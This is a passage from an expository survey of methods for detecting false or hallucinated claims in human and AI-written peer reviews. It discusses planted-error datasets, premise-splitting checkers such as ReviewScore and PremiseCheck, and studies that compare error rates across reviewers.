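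Hyperbole causes a similar problem. A model might change "The gains are large" to "The gains are enormous." The paper may not contradict the second version, and many readers would call both versions opinions. HalluPeer's definition and most of its prompts for LLM judges exclude opinions. A judge that follows such a prompt should therefore accept the new sentence, but the scoring would count this as a missed error. The fine-tuned models learn from the labels, so they can learn to flag such sentences. Part of their lead over GPT-5.2 may come from learning what the collection labels as a hallucination, as well as from getting better at checking papers.

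The proportion of doubtful labels is unknown, but it could be estimated by comparing a few hundred of the altered sentences with the papers. A stricter filter would also help reduce it. *HAD* (2025) describes a similar procedure for other kinds of text, in which GPT-4o planted errors and then checked each result against criteria for its type. Only 82.3% of the results passed. For reviews, the filter would also need access to the paper, since a sentence can be altered exactly as instructed and still be true.

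### Traces of editing

In HalluPeer, an LLM rewrote every sentence that contains a planted error, while the other sentences come unchanged from the original reviews. A fine-tuned model could therefore do well by recognising edited sentences, without comparing them with the paper.

This has happened with other collections. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that a simple detector given only the text of an answer reached an AUROC of 98% on HaluEval, a widely used collection of constructed hallucinations, and 71% on MedHallu, a medical one. Correct and hallucinated answers in HaluEval evidently differ so much in wording that a detector can tell them apart with almost no information about the facts.

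Lin and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they trained the Qwen3-32B detector only on errors planted by Qwen3-32B, then ran it on new test sets with errors planted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Its F1 fell by at most 2 points on Mistral's errors and rose slightly on Llama's. Second, they trained the detector on one conference and tested it on the other. It scored 0.90 on reviews and 0.91 on sentences when trained on NeurIPS and tested on ICLR, and 0.86 and 0.93 when trained on ICLR and tested on NeurIPS. They conclude that it detects inconsistencies in meaning and does not rely on superficial features of the wording.

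The tests make it unlikely that the detector depends on one model's editing patterns or one conference's style. But all three models followed the same instructions and edited the same kind of human prose. If LLMs tend to make a reviewer's sentences smoother or insert the same strong adjectives, every test set would contain those traces.

There are other reasons for doubt. The researchers limited the training input to 4,096 tokens, much less than a typical conference paper, so the model cannot have learned to search a whole paper at once. It also reproduces the boundaries of the planted errors very closely, with an F1 of 0.86 for marking exactly the right words, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5.2. In "The authors test on five datasets", a reader could reasonably mark either "five" or "five datasets" as the error. A model that usually makes the same choice as the editor has learned something about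 how the editor works, though this may be harmless.

Two further tests would help to settle the question. One is to withhold the paper, or substitute a different one, to see whether the F1 stays near 0.9. The other is to include sentences that an LLM has reworded without changing their meaning, to see whether the detector flags those too. The procedure already produces some such sentences, which its final filter discards. Lin and colleagues report neither test. Their best evidence against the suspicion comes from real reviews, where the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B caught the errors that experts had found but also raised many false alarms.

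### Reviews written with set faults

Researchers can also have an LLM write an entire review with a particular fault. In *TADDLE*, Duan and Li (2026) created nine reviewer personas, three competent and six deficient. One deficient persona misreads figures, misstates experimental details and complains that something is missing when it is in the appendix. The others are careless, hostile, biased, unhelpful or prone to criticism without evidence. The prompt forbids the model to reveal its persona.

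Four LLMs wrote 1,800 reviews of 50 ICLR 2025 papers in this way. HalluPeer assumes that the planting worked, but here eighteen experts scored each review from 1 to 5 without treating the persona as the correct answer. If a review scored below 4, they labelled it deficient and chose from six types of defect.

The experts' labels often differed from the personas. The test set consists of 90 reviews written by the model DeepSeek V3.2, 60 of them from deficient personas. The experts called only 28 of the 90 deficient, so they accepted at least 32 of the 60 reviews from deficient personas. The model may have ignored its instructions, or the experts may have missed some faults. The scale also allows a review with "minor oversights" to score 4, so a review with a small false claim could count as acceptable.

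The experts also found information errors (conclusions based on misreading the paper) in reviews that were not supposed to contain them. They labelled about 355 of the 1,080 reviews in the training set as having such errors, but only 120 of the 1,080 came from the persona that was supposed to make them, so at least about 235 of the labelled reviews came from other personas. These labels are not very reliable, however. When two experts labelled the same 90 reviews, their agreement had a kappa of 0.64 on whether a review was deficient but only 0.38 on whether it contained an information error.

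Duan and Li used the labels to train a detector, also called TADDLE. It uses four LLM tools to check facts, classify errors, look for constructive suggestions and assess tone. A fine-tuned model then decides whether the review is deficient. The detector identified deficient reviews with an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of 0.82. Flagging nothing would have given an accuracy of 69%. The best competitor, a much older kind of model called Longformer, had an F1 of 0.66, but with only 90 test reviews the difference was not statistically significant.

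Removing the fact-checking tool lowered TADDLE's F1 to 0.74, while removing the tool for bias and tone lowered it to 0.68. Tone seems to have been at least as useful as accuracy for finding deficient reviews. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find false claims. Duan and Li also acknowledge that the personas may leave recognisable traces in the text, and that the annotators may have noticed them.

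### Reviews of incomplete and empty papers

An older experiment provoked errors without instructing the model to make any. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave three automated reviewing systems an empty paper. AI Scientist and AgentReview reported that there was nothing to review, but LLM Review wrote that the paper presented a novel methodology and was well written. *Mycelium* uses the term "semi-natural" for errors that a model makes itself under conditions researchers have arranged to encourage them. An empty paper makes labelling easy, because any specific praise for its content is baseless.

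Ye and colleagues then supplied parts of real papers and compared the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. All three systems used GPT-4o.

| Content supplied | LLM Review | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

The researchers treat the small differences between the last two rows as a sign of hallucination. The ratings alone are poor evidence of that, because a rating isn't a factual claim about the paper. A system with little information about a paper might sensibly give it a typical score. The small differences do suggest that the methods and results had little influence on the ratings. The researchers got similar results with three open-weight models of the time, one of which, Llama-3.1-70B, rated papers higher when it had only the introduction.

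*Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) describes a similar experiment that looked at the text of the reviews. When an LLM received only a title, it reviewed content from the abstract of another paper in the same batch. In the example shown, its reviews made essentially the same points whether it received the title and abstract, those plus the introduction, or the full paper. An LLM that relies on the abstract to this extent could claim that the spam paper includes no tests of open-weight models, even if the user had uploaded Appendix B.

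## Experiments that split comments into premises before checking

In least-to-most prompting, a language model breaks a hard question into easier ones and solves them in turn. One ICLR reviewer wrote that a paper about this method "lacks insights on key questions", including whether the model can break down questions that are very different from the worked examples in its prompt, and what makes it combine the parts into a correct answer if it solves every part correctly.

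A checker can't do much with these sentences because the criticism is mostly an opinion and the questions are neither true nor false. But the comment depends on the premise that the authors do not show whether the model can break down unfamiliar questions. A reader can look this up, and if the authors do show it, the comment is misinformed. Ordinary claim splitting, as Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues use it, could easily lose this premise because it isolates what a reviewer asserts and filters out rhetorical questions. Two other teams have a language model write out the premises, including the unstated ones, before a checker judges them.

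### Rebuilding a comment as an argument

For ReviewScore, Ryu and colleagues built an engine that splits weaknesses with supporting reasons into premises, using Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the language steps. The model first copies the comment's main conclusion and the reviewer's stated reasons. With the paper as context, it then lists premises from which the conclusion should follow, adding unstated ones where necessary. It also translates the premises and conclusion into logical formulas.

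Next, a solver tests the logic. This is a program that looks for a way to make a set of formulas all true at once. If the premises are $P_1, \ldots, P_k$ and the conclusion is $C$, the conclusion follows exactly when the solver finds no way to satisfy

$$P_1 \land \cdots \land P_k \land \lnot C$$

Premises imply a conclusion when there is no situation in which every premise holds and the conclusion fails. Suppose a reviewer of the invented spam paper writes, "The results will be hard to reproduce, because the authors test only a commercial model." Let $M$ stand for "The authors test only a commercial model" and $R$ for "The results will be hard to reproduce." $M$ is the only premise, and the solver finds a situation in which $M$ is true and $R$ is false. The engine then reports to the model that its premises do not imply the conclusion, and the model can repair the argument by adding "If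 $M$, then $R$." The engine also sends back circular arguments, in which the conclusion is one of the premises.

The repaired argument passes this test even though Appendix B shows that $M$ is false. The solver tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so someone still has to judge whether each premise is true.

A second loop checks whether the argument is faithful to the comment. The model translates the formulas back into plain language, compares them with the original and explains any mismatch, and the engine uses that explanation to request a new version. In one case, a reviewer had suggested that another paper could have tried one prompt instead of several. Without the loops, the model concluded that the paper should have done so. With the loops, it concluded only that the alternative would have been interesting to evaluate.

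The engine allows up to ten rounds and needed about three on average. The loops raised the share of logically valid arguments from 89.5% to 100%, and the average faithfulness score people gave them from 2.9 to 4.5 out of 5.

A valid argument can still leave out part of the comment. Without the loops, the model listed both of the reviewer's complaints about least-to-most prompting as premises but left out a step linking them to the conclusion. With the loops, it stated only the complaint that the authors don't show whether the model can break down unfamiliar questions. The other complaint, that they don't explain how the model combines its partial answers, appeared only in a conditional premise, roughly "If the authors fail to explain one thing or the other, they fail to provide insights." Because of the "or", the argument is valid with just one of the complaints. Ryu and colleagues class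 the result as faithful, but if the reviewed paper had explained how the model combines its partial answers, checking the premises would not reveal the reviewer's mistake.

### How well models agreed with experts

Ryu and colleagues then gave eight LLMs the papers and the same five-point scales their experts had used. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the lowest and highest result for each kind of review point. Kappa is weighted to penalise large differences in score more than small ones.

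| Review points | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses without supporting reasons | 0.00 to 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Weaknesses with supporting reasons | 0.30 to 0.48 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Questions | 0.48 to 0.58 | 0.19 to 0.43 |
| All | 0.38 to 0.48 | 0.26 to 0.38 |

These results are weak. GPT-5, which had the highest overall F1, flagged 57% of the misinformed points, and 42% of its flags were correct. The experts found roughly 18% of the points misinformed, so flagging every point would give an F1 of about 0.30.

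The set-up put the models at a disadvantage. Ryu and colleagues left out reasoning models, ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and withheld figures and appendices to save money. A model tested this way could not have found the open-weight test in Appendix B.

Scoring premises separately improved agreement with the experts. When Gemini 2.5 Flash gave each reasoned weakness a single overall score, its F1 against the experts' overall scores was 0.14. When it scored each premise and flagged any weakness with a false one, its F1 against expert labels made the same way was 0.47. GPT-5's F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.48. Part of this gain comes from the premise-based labels counting more weaknesses as errors. Song and colleagues report an error rate of 5% by overall rating, at which flagging every weakness would give an F1 of about 0.10, and 21% by weakest premise, at which it would give about 0.35.

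Kappa is better evidence, since it corrects for chance agreement. Gemini's kappa rose from 0.12 for overall scores to 0.39 for scores on single premises, and the three other models in this comparison also improved. Weighting the premises by how trivial they were and averaging them added little, partly because people and models disagreed about what counts as trivial.

Ryu and colleagues also examined why models and experts disagreed. In nearly all disagreements about questions and reasoned weaknesses, the model either misunderstood or reasoned badly, or gave the same score as a minority of the experts. In one example of bad reasoning, the premise was that a method uses the prompt "let's do this step by step". All three experts gave it a 5, for definitely true. Claude Sonnet 4 described the premise as mostly correct but gave it a 2 because the actual wording was "Let's think step by step".

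Some disagreements are not clearly model errors. On the question about ReAct that had divided the experts, two Claude models agreed with the expert who said that the paper did not answer it. The models' reasons seem good, but the scoring counted this against them. Among weaknesses without supporting reasons, 36% of disagreements arose because the statement was a value judgment or gave no reason to assess. Splitting can't help much with such comments because they contain no argument to split.

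Giving Claude Sonnet 4 the authors' replies raised its overall F1 from 0.45 to 0.50. But F1 fell from 0.22 to 0.13 for weaknesses without supporting reasons, and Ryu and colleagues suspect that the authors' bias influenced the model.

A newer model does better. For PaperCritic, Ryu and colleagues had GPT-5.4, with a high reasoning setting, judge whether the premises of 226 review points were correct. It agreed with three experts about as well as they agreed with one another (an average rank correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.64 among the experts), although this comparison covered only seven papers. Small general-purpose models did much worse. The scores of one with 4 billion parameters had almost no correlation with GPT-5.4's, and training it to imitate GPT-5.4 raised the correlation only to 0.41.

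### PremiseCheck

Having a large model read the whole paper for every premise is expensive. In PremiseCheck, which Song and colleagues released in October 2026, a large model writes the premises and a much cheaper one checks them against the paper. The cheaper one is a decision model, which takes a text and a statement and returns the probability that the statement holds. Song and colleagues mainly used Jev, which TypeSafe AI announced in September 2026. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev returns choices, scores and probabilities instead of free text, so other software can use its output directly.

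PremiseCheck has four steps:

1. GPT-5.5 receives only the comment and writes one to six premises, each a sentence that makes sense on its own. For a question, it writes what the reviewer takes for granted. The prompt tells it not to add facts that the reviewer did not state or imply.
2. Jev reads each premise without the paper and estimates the probability that the paper alone could settle it. If this is at least 0.5, PremiseCheck treats the premise as being about the paper, and otherwise as general knowledge.
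3. Jev reads the paper with each premise. For a premise about the paper, it estimates the probability that the premise is true according to the paper. For general knowledge, it estimates the probability that the premise is simply true.
4. The lowest of these probabilities becomes the comment's score.

If $p_i$ is the probability for premise $i$, the score of comment $c$ is

$$s(c) = \min(p_1, \ldots, p_k)$$

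A low score means that the comment probably contains an error. Suppose a reviewer of the spam paper asks, "Why do the authors test only a commercial model, when open-weight models are standard for this task?" With invented probabilities, the result might look like this:

| Premise | Probability that the paper can settle it | Type | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper tests a classifier built on a commercial model | 0.97 | Paper | 0.98 |
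| The paper tests no open-weight model | 0.95 | Paper | 0.06 |
| Open-weight models are standard for spam detection | 0.10 | Knowledge | 0.70 |

The comment's score is 0.06, and the area chair can start by checking the premise with that score. Step 2 matters for the third premise because the authors may never discuss what is standard, so asking whether the premise is true according to the paper would lower its probability for no good reason. On a set of machine learning comments, skipping step 2 lowered AUROC from 61.8% to 58.8%.

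For natural-science reviews, GPT-5.5 labels the premises instead of Jev, and Jev estimates whether the paper contradicts each one. Asking Jev whether the paper supports each premise reduced AUROC from 67.5% to 63.3%.

### Accuracy, cost and time

Song and colleagues used the expert labels in ReviewFact to compare PremiseCheck with GPT-5.5, which judged each whole comment against the paper. Costs and times are relative to GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning, and the ranges cover the three fields.

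| System | NLP: AUROC | Machine learning: AUROC | Natural science: AUROC | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 63.2% | 66.9% | 67.8% | 100% | 100% |
| PremiseCheck, medium reasoning | 63.0% | 68.7% | 67.5% | 47–51% | 61–96% |
| PremiseCheck, no reasoning | 63.1% | 63.7% | 66.0% | 20–25% | 22–45% |
| Jev alone, whole comment | 49.9% | 61.2% | 58.7% | About 2% | 2–4% |

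On the NLP reviews, GPT-5.5 took 6.3 seconds and cost 2.2 cents per comment, while PremiseCheck took 5.1 seconds and cost 1.1 cents. Their similar accuracy is well established only for NLP, where the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 2.3 points better. For machine learning, with only 46 errors, the interval runs from 9.4 points worse to 11.7 points better.

The improvement over Jev alone shows that splitting comments into premises accounts for most of the gain. In one NLP comment, the reviewer implied that the authors had not tested other large models such as OPT and GPT-3. Jev gave the whole comment a probability of 0.62, but gave one of its premises only 0.07. Song and colleagues chose this example because the two scores differ so much, but the overall results show the same pattern. Four decision models scored between 50% and 57% on whole comments, and all came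 within about one point of GPT-5.5 when they checked premises instead. Using GPT-5.5 to check the premises was no more accurate than using Jev and cost six times as much.

Song and colleagues also tested Jev on 452 premises about papers from the ReviewScore collection, 33 of them false. Jev's AUROC was 83.8% and GPT-5.5's was 81.2%, but neither model scored above 68% on whole comments with the ReviewFact labels. Song and colleagues say people wrote these premises, whereas Ryu and colleagues say their engine wrote the premises in the main collection and people scored them. In either case, the writer had access to the paper, but GPT-5.5 does not when it writes premises for PremiseCheck. That may explain some of the gap between 83.8% on these premises and 68.7% on machine learning comments. Another reason is that the checker can make several errors on a single comment.

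PremiseCheck's cost advantage depends on checking comments one at a time, as a tool might do while a reviewer is still writing. Once the review is finished, a model can read the paper once and judge all the comments together. GPT-5.5 without reasoning scored 67.8% on the NLP reviews this way, at 8% of the reference cost, compared with 49.3%, no better than guessing, when it judged comments separately. Seeing the other comments may help the model understand each one.

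PremiseCheck reached 69.0% in this setting at 20% of the reference cost, with Jev answering 16 versions of each question, half about support and half about contradiction. The difference from GPT-5.5 is not statistically significant, so GPT-5.5 is better value for finished reviews unless the user wants to see the premises. Averaging the two systems' rankings gave the best result, 71.5%, at 28% of the reference cost.

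### The minimum rule

Taking the lowest probability makes sense because a single false premise can undermine a comment. In the example about open-weight models, the mean of the three probabilities is 0.58, which would hide the error. On machine learning comments, with an earlier set of premises, the lowest probability gave an AUROC of 61.8% and the mean gave 59.4%. When the labels also counted errors of judgment, which often don't depend on any one false premise, the mean did slightly better, at 54.7% against 53.3%.

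The drawback is that one false alarm is enough to condemn a correct comment. Suppose all six premises of a comment are true, and the checker has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$$

For a comment with three premises, close to the average of 3.3 for the NLP comments, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. This figure assumes that the checker's errors on different premises are independent. However, premises from one comment often concern the same experiment, so a checker that misreads the paper may get several of them wrong together. The false alarms would then fall on fewer comments.

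The effect is clear with MiniCheck, the small fact-checking model. Its 7-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 59.5% on whole comments, but only 54.0% when it replaced Jev in PremiseCheck. It gave a probability below 0.3 to 25.5% of premises that did not claim an omission, compared with 11.2% for Jev. If each comment had three premises and those rates applied independently, MiniCheck would give at least one score that low to 59% of comments, and Jev to 30%. Most of these premises are presumably true, since few comments contain errors.

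Fewer premises should therefore mean fewer false alarms. For machine learning reviews, Song and colleagues used a prompt that allows at most four premises, only one of them general knowledge. The prompt gave an AUROC of 68.7%, compared with 60.8% for the prompt they used on NLP reviews. They seem to have had no separate comments for choosing between prompts, so the higher figure may partly reflect choosing the prompt that did better on the test comments.

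Three annotators traced 85 of PremiseCheck's false alarms to their causes. They attributed 40 to how GPT-5.5 had written the premises, including 21 in which it added a claim the reviewer had not made. In one case, a reviewer was apparently describing evidence from another paper. GPT-5.5, which saw only that comment, changed "paper" to "the paper", and Jev correctly found the resulting premises false. The annotators attributed only 3 false alarms to a minor premise that set the minimum. That count understates the effect of using the minimum, because they assigned each failure to the earliest step that explained it, and an added premise does much more harm when it alone can decide the score.

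A checker that penalises any false premise also favours comments that assert less. Ryu and colleagues trained the PaperCritic reviewer partly with a reward for points whose important premises were all true. The share of its review points containing "can you" rose from zero to 72%, and those points were more likely to be judged sound. The researchers did not establish why, but asking for evidence commits the reviewer to less than saying the authors are wrong. The points may be more careful, or they may only be harder to fault.

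### What the scores mean in use

None of these systems is close to checking reviews reliably. A checker with an AUROC of 63% ranks a wrong comment as more suspect than a correct one 63 times in 100, compared with 50 times for random guessing.

In the NLP reviews, longer comments are more often wrong, and word count alone predicts errors better than PremiseCheck or GPT-5.5 does when judging comments one at a time. Song and colleagues report that combining PremiseCheck with word count gave an AUROC of 70.2%, 3.3 points better than word count alone, which must therefore have scored about 67%. Both checkers still add some information, since they do better than chance among comments of similar length. But an area chair could not tell a reviewer that a comment is false because it is long, and a checker's score of this quality is not much better evidence.

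Song and colleagues also simulated flagging the most suspicious 5% of NLP comments for a person to check. PremiseCheck's flags found errors two to three times as often as random flags would. Since 4.8% of the comments contain an error, only about 10% to 14% of the flags would be correct. The person would check 323 of the 6,466 comments and find 31 to 46 of the 308 known errors. GPT-5.5 did little better than random flagging, although its AUROC was similar to PremiseCheck's.

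Reading the three most suspicious comments on each paper is more productive. Doing so found an error in 40% of the papers that had one when PremiseCheck judged all the comments in a review together, compared with 29% for GPT-5.5.

PremiseCheck also shows the person which premise to check. In one machine learning review, it gave a probability of 0.04 to the premise that the paper had no summary of its takeaways, and the authors replied that every experiment section ended with one. But a low probability does not prove that a premise is false. In another review, Jev also gave 0.04 to the premise that Section 1 did not cite CLIP, a well-known model that links images and text. The reviewer was right, and the authors added the citation. The paper already cited CLIP in Section 4, which probably caused Jev's error.

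## Counts of false claims in real human and AI reviews

Two teams have counted false claims in real reviews. Duarte and colleagues used an LLM judge and found about one hallucination for every three human reviews. Lin and colleagues had experts search by hand and found about one for every 58. Duarte and colleagues also had LLMs review the same papers, and found fewer hallucinations in the LLM reviews than in the human ones.

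### An LLM judge on 30 papers

Duarte and colleagues expected AI reviews to contain more false claims than human ones. They drew 30 papers at random from ICLR 2021, whose reviewers wrote before ChatGPT existed. They compared the human reviews with reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Each LLM received the paper's text and a score that a human reviewer had given the paper, so the AI reviews were about as favourable as the human ones.

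Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the claims from every review, and a small classifier dropped about 25% of them as uncheckable. Gemini 3.0 Flash then judged the rest under the conservative rule, which passes any claim that could plausibly come from a misunderstanding.

The human reviews averaged 0.32 hallucinations each. Among the LLMs, Qwen3-235B averaged the most, at 0.17, and DeepSeek-V3.1 the fewest, at 0.03. Duarte and colleagues concluded that factual accuracy is not a reliable sign of who wrote a review. A detector that treated a lack of errors as a sign of AI would wrongly flag reviews by careful people.

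The gap is wider when false claims are measured as a share of all claims, because AI reviews contain more claims. Human reviews average about 23 claims and AI reviews about 32 across the full collection that Duarte and colleagues assembled.

| Reviewer | Hallucinations per review | Claims per review | Hallucinations per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.32 | 23 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.17 | 32 | 0.5 |
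| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.03 | 32 | 0.1 |

The last column is approximate because it applies averages from 800 papers to a sample of 30 and assumes that all four LLMs write the same number of claims. It also counts the claims that the classifier dropped. Without them, the human rate would be about 1.9 per 100, and the AI rates would rise in the same proportion if the classifier dropped the same share of AI claims.

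The sample is small. At the collection's average for ICLR 2021, 30 papers would have about 117 human reviews and 67 from each LLM. The human figure would then be based on about 37 flagged claims, Qwen's on 11 and DeepSeek's on 2. If errors occurred independently, the rough 95% intervals would be 0.22 to 0.42 for the human reviews and 0.07 to 0.27 for Qwen's, so the difference between those two could be partly luck. The gap between DeepSeek and the human reviewers is too large to explain that way.

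### Why the AI reviews had fewer hallucinations

Duarte and colleagues suggest that LLMs are more cautious than human reviewers and engage with papers more superficially, so they make fewer specific claims that could be false. Their examples give this some support. One DeepSeek review claims that "Results vary significantly across environments, suggesting task-dependent effectiveness", which would be hard to get wrong about almost any paper with several experiments. A human reviewer of another paper complained that the authors introduce an abbreviation twice with conflicting definitions, which is easy to check and easy to get wrong. But the DeepSeek review also makes some specific claims, naming two standard methods that it says the authors left out.

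If specific claims were equally likely to be false whoever wrote them, Qwen's reviews would need about half as many specific claims as the human ones to explain the counts of false claims, and DeepSeek's would need less than a tenth as many. Yet AI reviews contain about 40% more claims overall. Half is believable, but a tenth is much less so. Counting the names, numbers and statements about missing experiments in each set of reviews would directly test whether AI reviews make fewer specific claims.

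The LLMs also had advantages unrelated to caution. They date from 2025, so their training data may have included the published ICLR 2021 papers and their public reviews. They and the judge also worked from text extracted from the PDF, while the human reviewers could look at the figures. If a human reviewer correctly described a curve in a plot, the judge might mark the description as invented because the curve didn't appear in the text.

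The judge is a Gemini model, as are two of the four reviewing models, so it may favour them. Favouritism can't explain why DeepSeek, which is not a Gemini model, had the fewest flags. More generally, LLMs may misread the same passages in the same way, and a judge that shares a reviewer's misreading won't flag the false claim.

Duarte and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand and found them largely accurate, but they did not measure its recall. They prompted the judge to be extremely conservative, so it probably left out many errors. If it did not count human misreadings, as the prompt required, the human reviews contain more than 0.32 false claims each on average, and the AI reviews probably also contain more than it counted.

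The judge probably did not excuse misreadings consistently, though. In the ReviewCritique annotations, experts found only 2 statements with no basis in the paper across 380 human reviews, but roughly 300 sentences that misunderstood or overlooked something. The judge's rate of 0.32 per review is about 60 times the experts' rate of baseless statements. Some of its flags may be wrong numbers or other errors that the experts categorized differently, but many are probably ordinary misreadings. If so, the human figure includes careless mistakes as well as invented content, and so does the comparison with AI reviews.

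### A hand search of 1,161 reviews

Lin and colleagues wanted to test their detectors on real errors. Two experts checked 1,161 NeurIPS 2024 reviews against the submissions for hallucinations, without seeing any detector's output. They found 20, or 1.7 per 100 reviews.

That is nearly twenty times lower than the 0.32 that Duarte and colleagues found, although the HalluPeer definition is much broader and makes no exception for misunderstandings. Even DeepSeek's rate of 0.03 is higher than the rate in the hand search.

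Lin and colleagues also ran their fine-tuned detector on a larger set of 13,803 NeurIPS 2024 reviews. Two experts each inspected about half of 200 consecutive flags, and a senior expert joined them for likely and uncertain cases. They confirmed 11 of the 200 flags, or 5.5%.

Some of the 11 are small slips. One reviewer wrote that the authors used the language model Phi-3, when they had used Phi-2. Another called a method "intent-coupled" instead of "intent-assisted". Others would matter more to an author. One reviewer wrote that a method minimises a quantity that the authors maximise. Another praised a system for being faster than its competitors and said it was also more accurate than most of them, when several were more accurate than the system.

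### Why the two counts differ

The counts use different units, but this explains little. Duarte and colleagues counted hallucinated claims, so a review with three of them adds three. In the hand search, the 20 positives are apparently reviews, so a review with three errors would count once. If the errors in the ICLR reviews were spread at random, with an average of $\lambda = 0.32$ per review, the share of reviews with at least one would be

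$$1 - e^{-0.32} \approx 0.27$$

That is still 16 times the 1.7% found in the hand search. Errors probably cluster in careless reviews, but clustering alone would explain the gap only if each of those reviews contained about 19 errors.

The conference and year also differ, and some NeurIPS 2024 reviewers may have used LLMs. If AI reviews contain fewer false claims, LLM use would lower the count, but not enough to explain the difference. At the rate Duarte and colleagues measured, even a set of reviews written entirely by DeepSeek would have had 0.03 false claims per review.

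False alarms by the judge are a more serious possible explanation. The judge checked about 17 claims per human review, so wrongly flagging just 1.8% of correct claims would produce the whole difference. Even if the judge was right about 98% of correct claims, most of the hallucinations it counted could be false alarms.

The AI reviews help estimate how many of the judge's flags on human reviews were false alarms. The judge checked about 24 claims per AI review and flagged 0.03 per DeepSeek review. Even if all of those flags were wrong, its false positive rate on DeepSeek's claims was only about 0.12%. At that rate, false alarms would account for about 0.02 of the 0.32 flags per human review. The judge could have made more mistakes on human text, which is often terse and may refer to figures it could not see. But its false positive rate would have to be about 14 times higher on human text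 to explain all 0.32 flags, and the hand check of its verdicts should have revealed that.

False claims that the experts missed probably account for more of the difference. The judge received one claim at a time with the full paper, while the experts read whole reviews. At 17 checkable claims per review, the 1,161 reviews contain close to 20,000 claims. The PeerReview Bench scientists took about nine minutes per criticism, and at that pace checking every claim would have taken about 3,000 hours. The two experts are unlikely to have done that, and more likely noticed errors that stood out, such as a wrong number, and missed false complaints about missing experiments that they could have refuted only by searching an appendix.

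Other annotations support this. The ReviewCritique experts, who could read the authors' rebuttals, marked about 0.9 factual errors per human review, roughly 50 times the rate found in the hand search under a similarly broad definition.

Two independent readers could have estimated how many errors they both missed. If one finds $n_1$ errors, the other $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, the total is roughly

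$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one expert had found 15 of the 20 errors and the other 12, with 7 in common. The estimated total would be about 26 errors, so the experts would have missed about 6. The true total would probably be higher, because readers tend to overlook the same well-hidden errors. Lin and colleagues give only the combined total of 20.

Inattention is only part of the explanation, however. In the check of 200 flags, the experts were looking at particular passages and still rejected 189. The detector raises many false alarms, but the experts may also have applied a stricter standard than the written definition. For each of the 11 confirmed cases, Lin and colleagues compared the reviewer's words with a quotation from the paper. Such a comparison can easily refute a false threshold, but not an unsupported claim like "Training took four days," which the definition also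 covers. If the experts used the same standard in the hand search, they mostly counted contradictions.

Judges can also differ this much on the same reviews. When Lin and colleagues ran LLMs on the 1,161 reviews, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 20 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B flagged 396. A twentyfold difference between two studies that used different judges and different reviews is therefore less surprising.

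The 1.7% is best treated as a minimum, because it counts only errors that an expert notices while reading and can refute with a quotation. The 0.32 may be closer to the number of false claims that a patient reader could find, but it depends on one judge and perhaps 37 flags. Running the same judge on the 1,161 NeurIPS reviews, and having the experts check everything it flagged, would show how much of the gap comes from errors the experts missed.

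### The AAAI-26 reviews

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that produced the AI reviews for AAAI's 2026 meeting. GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. In early trials, the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so the organisers also supplied a version converted to structured text. After drafting a review, the model checked it against the paper for unsupported claims and factual problems, then revised it.

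The organisers asked authors, reviewers and senior committee members to rate individual reviews, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for accurately identifying technical errors in the paper, but also 0.22 points higher on the statement that the review itself contained technical errors. "Factual Errors and Misreadings" was among the five most common complaints about the pilot in the written comments.

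These ratings are not counts of false claims, so they may not contradict what Duarte and colleagues found, even though they appear to show the opposite. "Technical errors" can include bad mathematical reasoning as well as false statements about the paper. Participation was voluntary and the organisers had labelled the AI reviews, so people who distrust AI may have looked harder for mistakes. A longer review can also contain more errors in total but fewer per claim, and respondents complained about the length of the AI reviews.

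The overall averages also compare ratings from different mixes of people. Authors gave about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, where other reviewers gave most of them. If authors are quicker than reviewers to find errors in criticism of their own work, the human reviews were judged more harshly, and the 0.22 understates the difference.

The result would fit the explanation Duarte and colleagues give for theirs. The AAAI system had instructions to verify equations, proofs and tables, and a reviewer who does that makes many specific claims. Such a system could plausibly find more errors in papers, and also make more errors itself, than a cautious, superficial one.

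Biswas and colleagues counted one kind of false claim, false citations. They used GPTZero's software to check the 1,356 citations in 100 of the AI reviews. It marked 8 as uncertain and 2 as fake. When people looked these up, all 8 uncertain citations were correct, as was one of the 2 marked fake, which cited a technical manual. The other cited a real paper but gave the wrong venue. They found no invented works, although they did not check by hand the 1,346 citations that the software accepted.

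### Claude Opus 4.8 and paid experts

King and Worthington compared a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, with stronger human reviewers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. The comparison used 134 of these reviews, covering 124 manuscripts, which Claude also reviewed. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews had "about a third the rate of incorrect claims" and no fabricated sources.

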